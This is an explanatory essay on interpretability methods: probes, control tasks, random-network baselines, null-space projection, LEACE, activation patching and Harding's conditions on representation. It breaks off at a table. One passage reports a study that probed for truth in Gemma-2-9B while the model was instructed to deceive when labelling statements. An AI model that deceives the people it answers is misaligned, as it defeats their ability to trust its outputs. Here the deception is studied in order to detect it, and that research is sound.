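The need for proxies comes from her condition on use. To test whether the downstream system uses information about grammatical number, we have to reduce the information as that system reads it. We know every multiplication the downstream system performs, but this doesn't tell us how, or whether, it reads number. If it began with a probe for number and then worked only from that probe's prediction, we could edit the prediction. Trained networks aren't built that way. Harding therefore considers a whole set of probes that are plausible stand-ins for the downstream system's way of reading the property, and suggests two constraints on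 membership:

- Linearity: the probe must be linear.
- Size: no smaller proxy from the same family may be at least as successful. For linear probes, size is the rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions the probe reads. For other probes, it might be the number of hidden units.

She calls both constraints defeasible, so evidence about a particular network can overrule them, and she leaves the full list of constraints open. The linearity constraint is justified only to the extent that the linear representation hypothesis holds for the property and network in question. The size constraint is fairly weak, because it rules out only probes that a smaller probe can match. If we measure success by accuracy, it would not rule out the 1,000-unit probe, which is 0.1 points more accurate than the 10-unit one.

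Harding interprets control tasks as a further constraint. On her reading, their users assume that the downstream system couldn't be handling the information by memorisation, so a probe that can memorise is a poor proxy for that system. This assumption needs evidence, because the downstream part of a language model usually has far more parameters than a probe and could have memorised facts about particular words from its huge amount of training text. Harding also describes the method as selecting only probes whose design makes them unable to memorise. Applied strictly, this would have ruled out every probe Hewitt and Liang tested, because even their most selective one got 64.0% of the random tags right.

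A probe used as a locator only has to indicate a promising place to intervene, so a low-rank linear probe can work well even if the downstream system reads the property non-linearly. Locators are useful because testing interventions at every layer takes much more compute than training simple probes. Harding notes that restricted probes often succeed only in a run of intermediate layers, which suggests where to intervene.

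Different measures can favour different layers. In ELMo, a linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Description length was shorter on the first layer, at 85 kilobits against 103. The probe was more selective on the second layer only because it scored lower on random tags there, so the higher selectivity is weak evidence that part of speech is easier to read from that layer.

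Researchers also use probes to find when a property emerges during training. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes for twelve properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models, and scored most of them by selectivity against control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's. They also measured how strongly the model's training loss responded to changes along the directions the probes had found. The first clear peak in that response came before the steepest rise in selectivity for eleven of the twelve properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated the common assumption that changes in a probe's score directly reflect when a model acquires a property.

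### When an untrained network passes the test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have the same weakness and checks them on networks with random weights.

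The paper's procedure is to train a probe on the real network, then train the same kind of probe on 100 randomised copies. If k of the copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / 101

The lowest possible value is about 0.01, when no copy matches the real network. With only 20 copies it would be 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test doesn't need much compute.

The first experiment used BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, a linear probe on the average vector for each sentence predicted whether the sentiment was positive or negative much better than random guessing. But the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised copies at any layer.

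A linear probe can detect sentiment in a randomised network because the network still tends to give different words different vectors, and averaging these over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contained. With enough labelled sentences, the probe can learn to associate the information left by words like "terrible" with negative sentiment. The network only has to preserve that information, since the probe learns its connection to sentiment from the labels. The result doesn't prove that training added nothing, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and a larger experiment might have confirmed it.

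For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model encodes the latitude and longitude of places. It measured this with R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a linear probe can predict. For comparison, the paper kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer. So the model learned something about geography in the layers above the word vectors, but comparing the probe with random guessing would greatly exaggerate how much.

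Voita and Titov had made a similar comparison with ELMo, also keeping its trained word vectors. For part of speech on the first contextual layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% with the trained layers and 95.7% with random ones. Description length under the variational code differed more, at 209 kilobits for the trained layers and 273 for the random ones. But the measure was fallible. For coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

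These probes do show that the activations carry information. By Harding's definition, even a random network's activations can carry information about sentiment, because someone can train a successful probe on them. But a probe's success alone doesn't show that the network learned to compute sentiment or organised its activations around it. The relevant measure for that claim is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on a randomised one.

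### Confounds

A comparison with random networks won't show whether a probe succeeds by detecting the wrong property. Suppose someone trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, but most of the true statements are plain sentences and most of the false ones are answers to questions. The probe could do very well by detecting the prompt's format. It would pass a held-out test with the same imbalance, and it might do better on a trained network than on a random one, because training can make the format easier to detect.

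The most direct remedy is to test the probe on inputs that have one property but not the other, such as true answers and false plain sentences. Harding mentions the same idea for experiments that intervene on activations.

When such inputs are scarce, researchers can adapt control tasks to the confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives every vector at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate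 but breaks any finer link between vector and label. A probe that uses only position should therefore do about as well on shuffled labels as on real ones.

All 50 real probes at the layers the paper focused on beat their shuffled controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing scores 0.5. The same design would work for prompt format. Researchers could shuffle the true and false labels within each format and see how much of the probe's score remains, though the design can only rule out confounds that somebody has thought of.

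### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, as the encrypted layer in the previous section illustrated. A probe can also fail because it is too simple, as a linear probe is in the exclusive-or case, or because it was trained badly or on too few examples. Or the researcher may have looked at the wrong word's vector, since a model could store whether the subject is singular or plural at the verb.

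If a researcher has tried a range of probes, trained them well and shown that they succeed elsewhere, for example on another layer with the same number of examples, their failure supports only the claim that probes of this kind can't easily extract the property from these activations. If the probes are also good proxies for the downstream system, their failure is some evidence that the system can't easily extract the property either. Restricting the family of probes makes success more informative but failure less so, because a narrower family misses more of the ways the activations could encode the information.

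Proving that information is absent takes a different kind of argument. If two inputs have different labels but exactly the same activation vector, nothing that reads only that vector can tell them apart. This happens by design in models like GPT-3, which process text from left to right. In "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", the model computes the vector for "doctor" from the words up to that point. Changing "she" to "he" leaves that vector unchanged, so no probe could use it to tell the two sentences apart.

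## How can one test whether the network uses the information?

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property, because researchers train the probe and the network separately. Belinkov calls this gap a disconnect. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations while the network is running and see how this affects the output.

### Use as a counterfactual

Harding's condition on use is counterfactual. Suppose we edit the activation vector h(s) so that the downstream system can read less information about Z from it, and otherwise leave the vector unchanged. If the output would then get worse, the network uses that information on input s.

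Write h for the original vector and h′ for the edited one. Harding's ablate condition says that for every successful proxy probe g for Z,

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

She uses proxy probes to stand in for the ways the downstream system might read the property, and she measures the information in a single vector by how certain a probe's prediction is. If a probe's prediction moves from 90/10 to 70/30, its entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.881 bits, which meets the condition for that probe even though the prediction hasn't reached 50/50.

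The control condition covers everything else. For every other property Y, and every successful proxy probe g for Y,

D(g(h) ‖ g(h′)) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the bound on mutual information. Here it compares a probe's predictions before and after the edit, and it is 0 when they are identical. If the edit moves a probe for Y from 90/10 to 88/12, the divergence is about 0.003 bits, which few people would count as damage to Y. A move from 90/10 to 50/50 gives 0.531 bits, and in that case the edit has damaged Y.

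Harding calls an edit that meets both conditions an ablate intervention. The network uses the information about Z on input s if and only if such an intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

### What counts as expected damage

Harding illustrates the last phrase with an example from an anonymous referee. A language model has to continue "The man with the children". The subject is "man", so the verb should be singular, although "children" is closer to it. Before the edit, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model was using that information, both probabilities should move towards 50%.

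Suppose instead that the model now gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%. If the right word was "is", the output is worse, but the model still strongly prefers a singular verb. The result is therefore no evidence that the edit removed information about grammatical number that the model relied on. The edit seems to have disturbed tense. Harding suggests treating unexpected kinds of damage as evidence that the edit broke the control condition.

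The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. English verbs such as "waved" and "slept" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so removing information about the subject's number shouldn't make the model worse at choosing between them. If it does, the edit has probably affected something else. Starting from inputs the model gets right also helps, because it's less clear how much worse an already wrong answer should become.

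### Why every proxy matters

Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, *a* and *b*, that are both 1 when a sentence's subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. A researcher trains a probe that happens to read only *a*. It gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 when *a* is 1, 0.5 when *a* is 0, and 0.1 when *a* is −1. The downstream system reads only *b*, and gives a plural verb the same probabilities for the same values of *b*.

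For "The man with the children", the vector is (−1, −1). The table shows what happens when we set one or both coordinates to 0.

| Edit | Vector | Entropy, probe on *a* | Entropy, probe on *b* | Probability of singular verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.9 |
| *a* set to 0 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.9 |
| *b* set to 0 | (−1, 0) | 0.469 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both set to 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

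The researcher sets *a* to 0. Her probe's entropy rises to its maximum and the output doesn't change, so she concludes that the network doesn't use number. She is wrong, because the network was getting number from *b*. Requiring the entropy to rise for every proxy prevents this mistake. A probe that reads *b* is as successful and as small as hers, so it is also a proxy. Its entropy hasn't changed, so setting *a* to 0 isn't an ablate intervention.

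Since nobody can train every possible proxy, Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. She also mentions a technique from Tucker and colleagues, who blank out random coordinates of the activation vector while training the probe. In our example, *a* would often be blanked out, so the probe would have to learn to use *b* as well.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they studied a linear probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model labelled factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was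 to each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the answer's sensitivity to them flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, although it shifted the probe's own reading the most. Removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The comparison also favoured the shared features, because they were selected partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. Still, much of what this probe read had little effect on the answer.

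### When the edit damages something else

In a modified version of the example, *a* still records the subject's number, but the network ignores it. *b* now records which noun is the subject, with −1 for the first noun and 1 for the second. The downstream system uses *b* to pick a noun, gets that noun's number from another position in the text, and makes the verb agree. When *b* is 0, the system gives both nouns equal weight.

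A researcher wants to remove number from this vector, but her edit sets both coordinates to 0. For "The man with the children", the probability of a singular verb drops from 0.9 to 0.5. This happens because the edit also removes the information about which noun is the subject. The network never used the number stored in this vector, so the researcher is wrong to conclude that it did, even though the drop matches what she expected.

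A probe for *b* would have revealed the problem, because its prediction goes from 90/10 to 50/50. That is a divergence of 0.531 bits, so the edit fails the control condition. Harding describes such a case, where an edit meant to target grammatical number also leaves BERT with a nonsensical parse of the sentence.

A better test sentence, such as one beginning "The men with the children", would also have caught it. Both nouns are plural, so a system that has lost track of the subject still gives the plural verb 0.9, whereas a system that was using the number in this vector would fall to 0.5.

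No one can fully check the control condition, because there is no complete list of other properties. Harding advises controlling for any property that appears in a plausible rival explanation, and including more rather than fewer, since extra probes take little effort. Researchers can also keep the edit small and compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If no edit can change one property without changing another, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

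### Null-space projection and amnesic probing

Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, approximates an ablate intervention for linear probes. With two labels, a linear probe reads a single direction, w. INLP subtracts from every activation vector the part that lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The probe now makes the same prediction for every input. The researcher trains a new probe on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until new probes do little better than always guessing the most common label. INLP works on our first two-coordinate example. If the first probe uses *a*, the next uses *b*, and removing both leaves no number information.

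Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

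| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the property's importance for the task. The result for phrase boundaries applies to this layer and this version of the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5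 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal.

The result for dependency labels shows very little about whether the network uses them, because INLP had removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is better, partly because the damage was what we'd expect from a model that had lost this information. With the word hidden, BERT began to replace function words with content words. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". In about 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, the number of noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

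Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully with coarse part-of-speech labels but reached only 73.8% with dependency labels, so removing the dependency information must have destroyed other information as well.

Harding explains that this happens because removing one property's direction also removes part of another's if the two aren't at right angles, and INLP does nothing to prevent this. The ablate condition also requires only a rise in entropy, but INLP pushes the linear probes to complete uncertainty.

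### Least-squares erasure

*LEACE* (2023) shows how to remove the same linear information with a much smaller edit. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, relies on a theorem that if the average activation vector is the same for every label, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on cross-entropy or any other convex loss. The converse is also true.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average score over a set of vectors equals its score on the average vector. For a convex loss, spreading the scores around their average can't reduce the expected loss. So the probe's expected loss on the real vectors is at least as high as it would be if we replaced each vector with the average for its label. If those averages are all the same, the probe can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant score would.

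The method makes the smallest change that brings the averages together:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With k labels, the method removes at most k − 1 directions. For 18 parts of speech, *LEACE* reports that the method removed 17 directions from BERT, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360.

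Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the amnesic probing experiments with both methods. BERT again started at 94.1%, and each random control removed as many directions as the method it was compared with.

| Property removed | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
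| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP hurt performance less than random removal did, so those runs give no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE hurt performance more than its control did for all three, which supports the original claim that BERT uses them all. But LEACE's effects are far smaller than INLP's. For example, removing coarse part of speech lowers performance by about 4 points with LEACE and 21 with INLP.

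Collateral damage probably explains most of that difference, but 4 points could also be an underestimate, because LEACE doesn't remove non-linear information. In the exclusive-or case from earlier, the singular vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the plural ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing. The full bit of information about number survives, and a later layer could still recover it by computing the exclusive-or.

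*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative when two groups have equal averages, because it can still rank one group above the other. Suppose singular vectors always score 0, while three quarters of the plural vectors score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen plural vector scores higher than a singular one three times out of four. A single unit with a threshold between 0 and 1 could pick out most of the plural vectors.

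*LEACE* conjectures that we can't prevent every non-linear probe from recovering a label without ruining the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the encrypted layer described earlier, for instance, we would have to find the label before we could erase it selectively.

### Gradient edits

Gradient edits work with any probe whose output varies smoothly with the activations, including non-linear ones. The researcher picks a target prediction, such as "plural", and calculates which small change to the activation vector would move the probe towards it fastest. She makes that change and repeats:

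h ← h − α∇L(h)

L is the probe's loss on the target, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and α sets the size of the step. Researchers usually set the target to a definite label, which flips the property, but Harding notes that a 50/50 target would ablate it.

She also proposes building the control condition into L. For each other property Y, the researcher adds a penalty that grows as a probe's prediction of Y moves away from its original value. This protects only the properties the researcher thought to include.

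The edit's value as a test also depends on the probe that guides it. In our first example, a gradient edit guided by the probe on *a* would change *a* and the probe's prediction but not the network's answer. The same procedure is a standard way to fool image classifiers with changes that people can hardly see, so a large change in a probe's prediction doesn't guarantee a comparable change in what the rest of the network uses.

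### Activation patching and the subspace illusion

Activation patching tests this without a probe. The researcher runs the network on "The man with the children" and on "The men with the children", then repeats the first run with the vector at "man" replaced by the one from "men". If the network now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", something in the replacement vector caused the change.

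The inserted vector is at least one the network produces on ordinary text. But the method depends on pairs of inputs that differ in a single property, and Harding points out that these are hard to find outside toy settings. Even "man" and "men" differ in more than number, because they are different words, and later layers might work out the number from the word's identity. She also objects that the method assumes the second vector represents its own input correctly. We can't assume this if we are testing whether the network represents the property correctly.

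Replacing a whole vector doesn't show which part of it matters. Researchers therefore often patch only the component along one direction v, of length 1:

h′ = h(s) + [v·(h(s′) − h(s))] v

This can create an effect unrelated to how the network normally works. Suppose coordinate *a* records number, as before, but the network ignores it and gets number from another position. Another coordinate, *c*, is 0 for every ordinary input, but setting it to 1 would push the network strongly towards a plural verb.

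The singular vector, written as (*a*, *c*), is (−1, 0), and the plural one is (1, 0). Replacing the whole singular vector with the plural one does not change the output, because *c* stays at 0. Patching only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, does change it. The difference between the vectors is (2, 0), and its component along v is (1, 1). Adding this component to the singular vector gives (0, 1), and the network switches to the plural verb. The diagonal correlates with number only through *a*, which the network ignores, and controls the output only through *c*, which never varies in normal use. Someone who saw only the correlation and the control could mistake the diagonal for the place where the network represents number.

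Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied that sensible explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice came from how researchers trained and evaluated the directions. Neither argument makes the diagonal in this example a good account of the network. An easy precaution is to patch the whole vector as well. If patching the part has a large effect and patching the whole has none, patching the part has probably activated a pathway that is normally inactive.

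### Backups and unusual activations

Harding mentions two further problems, both worse when the edit comes early in the network. Later layers may have a backup mechanism that hides the edit's effect, and the edit may push the vector so far from its usual values that the network behaves strangely.

Ablation can make a property look unused when the network has a backup for it. Suppose the network normally reads number from *a* but uses *b* whenever *a* is 0. Ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both harms performance. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had apparently rebuilt much of the property from what the projection left.

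One response is to look for the effect at the next layer, before a backup can act. Harding suggests converting that layer's activations into word predictions with the model's own output layer. *LEACE* instead erases the property at every layer in turn, which it calls concept scrubbing. Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

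For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Guessing from word frequencies alone would give 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that by using context, so this suggests that scrubbing also disrupted something else or produced activations that the later layers couldn't handle.

### How complete and selective are the edits?

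Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well several methods edit one property in a network's activations while preserving another. They used BERT and sentences like "The boy with the keys", with the verb hidden, and tried to edit the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the other noun ("keys"). To check each edit, they trained separate validation probes on different data.

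Completeness measures how close the edit brings the validation probe to the intended prediction, which is 50/50 for a removal and the opposite label for a flip. A score of 1 is perfect. If the probe still says 90/10 after a removal, completeness is 0.2. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method can't score well by doing nothing. These are the best settings for each method in BERT's final layer:

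| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient edits did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in the last three. The trade-off behind these scores, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that a more powerful edit may be more complete but may also do more unintended damage.

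AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, but AlterRep pushes the vector to the other side of the probes' boundaries, while INLP removes the probes' directions from it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the large difference in completeness comes from removal itself. The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on a vector without number, and their predictions for one may not mean much. If so, we can't infer from INLP's score of 0.33 how much information about number survived. Surviving non-linear information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because linear validation probes gave very similar results.

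Harding's ablate condition is easier to meet than a completeness of 1, because it requires only that uncertainty rise. Her control condition is much harder to meet than this experiment's selectivity test, which checks only one other property. Even AlterRep, the best performer, noticeably disturbed the grammatical number of the other noun.

Flipping a property is also a more specific test than removing it. Removing it should leave the model about equally likely to predict "lock" or "locks", but general damage to the activations could do the same. If the property is flipped, the model should predict the wrong verb form nearly every time, which random damage is unlikely to cause. With most settings of AlterRep, BERT's accuracy on these sentences fell from 98.6% to almost zero.

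## How can activations be wrong about an input?

Researchers can make BERT pick the wrong verb by flipping the subject's number in its activations. Networks also make mistakes without intervention, sometimes perhaps because an activation vector is wrong about the input. Harding's third condition requires that errors of this kind be possible. It is a separate condition because an activation vector can carry information about the input without being able to be wrong about it.

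### The disjunction problem

Suppose a unit in an image network is active for 90 out of 100 pictures of horses, 30 out of 100 pictures of cows at night, and nothing else. We would naturally say that the unit represents horses and is wrong about those 30 cows. But it could also represent "horse or cow at night", in which case it is right all 120 times it is active.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because we can always describe what a state represents as a disjunction ("this or that") of everything that sets it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with its best-known version, from 1984. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, note that Fred Dretske had discussed the essence of it a year earlier. Dretske's own theory based content on information. In a simplified form of that theory, a state represents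 X when the probability of X, given the state, is 1. For our unit:

P(horse | active) = 90/120 = 0.75

P(horse or cow at night | active) = 120/120 = 1

So the unit represents "horse or cow at night". The same reasoning applies to any other state. If a state ever occurs without X, the probability of X given that state is below 1, so the state doesn't represent X. This definition therefore makes error impossible. Smoke means fire in a similar sense, since smoke can't mean fire falsely, whereas beliefs and sentences can be false.

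A probability of 1 is a strict requirement. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation would be possible if content required only a positive correlation. Suppose our 200 pictures belong to a set of 1,000. When the unit is active, the probability of a horse rises from 0.1 to 0.75, so the unit represents horses and is sometimes wrong. But the probability of a cow at night also rises, from 0.1 to 0.25. By the same rule, the unit represents cows at night too and is wrong whenever a horse activates it, so the rule allows errors but doesn't determine which activations are errors.

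Another rule selects the candidate that makes the unit's state most probable. Our unit is active for 90% of the horses, 30% of the cows at night and 60% of the two groups combined, so the rule selects "horse". But it also favours causes closer to the unit. A picture affects the unit only through the previous layer, and if some pattern in that layer always activates the unit, the rule selects that pattern over "horse", by 100% to 90%. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids of them. None could rank "dog" above "dog or distant fox" and also rank the dog above the retinal state that the dog produces.

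One fix is to say that the unit represents only what activates it in good conditions, such as daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Fodor's objections. The first is that the unit might then represent "horse in daylight" instead of "horse". The second is that even if it means "horse" by day, we still need a reason to think it means the same at night, when it makes errors. Dretske applied his rule only to a training period, so that the state could be false afterwards. Neural networks have a literal training period, but their states can be wrong during training too. And if the training set included no cows at night, it doesn't show whether the unit learned "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

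Activations can also respond to something other than what they represent without being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of dogs without believing anything false. Similarly, a language model's activations for horses might respond to "Which animal does a jockey ride?" without error.

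Misrepresentation is a practical problem for interpretability. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and a philosopher named Steve, describes hypothetical researchers looking for a direction that is active exactly when horses are present. The network's real horse direction would fail this test if it sometimes responded to cows by mistake, and the researchers might conclude that it represents several unrelated things.

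Wentworth's example of a denoising network, which turns grainy pictures into clean ones, suggests that a better test is how later layers use the activation. Suppose the network receives a grainy picture of a cow at night and its horse direction becomes active. If the later layers then draw a mane, they are processing the cow as a horse. If they draw either a mane or horns, depending on the rest of the picture, the direction more plausibly represents something broader, such as "horse or cow at night".

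### Misrepresenting and not representing

Harding also looks for errors in how the downstream system uses a vector. If the pattern of activations carries no information about number, it doesn't represent number, and none of its vectors can be wrong about it. A vector can misrepresent number only if the pattern carries that information and the downstream system treats that vector as having a label distribution that differs from the true one.

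Activations can be wrong about an input because something went wrong upstream, or because the inputs have changed while the upstream system works as it always does. For example, a network trained on daylight pictures might start to receive pictures taken at night. Harding notes that some theories of representation wouldn't count the second case as misrepresentation.

Errors of this kind must be exceptions, because a probe learns its labels from the true answers. If a network used its "singular" vectors for every plural subject and its "plural" vectors for every singular one, the probe would learn the swapped code and detect no errors.

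### The modify and correct interventions

As with use, Harding's test edits a vector h into h′ and relies on proxy probes to stand in for the downstream system. Let q be a target distribution over the labels of Z. The edit satisfies the modify condition if, for every successful proxy probe g,

D(q ‖ g(h′)) < D(q ‖ g(h))

Every proxy's prediction has to move closer to the target. A modify intervention must also satisfy the control condition by leaving the information about other properties roughly unchanged.

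A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the true label distribution for that input. Harding says h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if a correct intervention improves the output "in an expected way".

When the input has a single true label, the divergence D(q ‖ g(h)) is the surprisal of that label under the probe. If the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.2, the surprisal is 2.32 bits. An edit that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.15 bits. An edit that raises the probability only to 0.3 also meets the condition, even if the probe still gives a wrong label a higher probability, so a researcher who sees no improvement after such a small edit should try a larger one.

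### Waltzes

Harding's example is a hypothetical mistake by BERT after further training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT judges this one ungrammatical:

"John danced waltzes across the room."

Perhaps BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", which would leave the sentence with two verbs in a row. To test this, a researcher edits the vector at "waltzes" so that every proxy gives "noun" a higher probability, while keeping the other properties steady. These are invented results that would support the explanation:

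| | Probability of "noun" | Probability of "grammatical" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After the edit | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the probability of "grammatical" had stayed at 0.3, the researcher would have no evidence that this vector caused the mistake. BERT might have misrepresented the word at another layer, or the problem might be the unusual phrase "danced waltzes". The researcher also has to edit a layer before the final one. Editing the final-layer vector at "waltzes" can't change the answer, because the grammar classifier in Harding's set-up takes only the final-layer vector at the first token as input.

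The probes could also be wrong about a vector that is correct. In the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one reader distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a feature that seems to detect cats also responds to raccoons, the model's cat detector may be at fault, or the method that found the feature may have identified the detector slightly inaccurately. The same reader adds that later circuitry might correct a detector's errors, in which case the model as a whole doesn't misrepresent the input. A correct intervention helps here because it tests the effect on the output. If the later layers already treat "waltzes" as a noun, changing the activations so that the probes also classify it as a noun shouldn't improve the output.

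The edit might improve BERT's answer only because it raises the probability of "grammatical" for any sentence, including "John danced waltzes across room the". The researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, taking a sentence that BERT correctly classifies as grammatical, such as "John danced tangos across the room", and pushing "tangos" towards "verb". If BERT's output depends on the part of speech as proposed, "grammatical" should become less likely. Harding suggests checking later layers too, where a probe for sentence structure might start to identify "waltzes" as the object of "danced" after the correction.

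A gradient edit that aims for "noun" approximates a correct intervention, though only one probe guides it. Copying in the vector for "tangos" is a less direct test because it shows what BERT would do with a vector from a different sentence, which isn't necessarily what BERT would do if it had represented "waltzes" correctly.

Under Harding's definition, a vector can count as a misrepresentation even if the proxies give the correct label the higher probability. Suppose every proxy initially gave "noun" a probability of 0.7. Editing the vector to raise that to 0.95 might still make BERT more likely to accept the sentence, and the original vector would then count as a misrepresentation. This fits Harding's informal description, since 70/30 differs from the true distribution of 100/0, but most of us would call it uncertainty. The explanation for BERT's mistake was that it treated "waltzes" as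 a verb, so the researcher should also check that the proxies gave "verb" the higher probability before the edit.

### Possible errors and actual errors

Harding's condition on representation requires only that a vector could be wrong, but her test looks for an actual error on a particular input. Such an error is enough to show that the condition is met, but it isn't necessary. A network that makes no errors on the task's inputs could still have vectors that would cause errors if they were different.

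Ayonrinde and Jaburi test whether a model can misrepresent a property Z. They take one input whose activations contain useful information about Z and another whose activations don't, then patch that information into the second input's activations. If this predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the second input for one that has Z, then Z is misrepresentable.

| | Harding | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
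|---|---|---|
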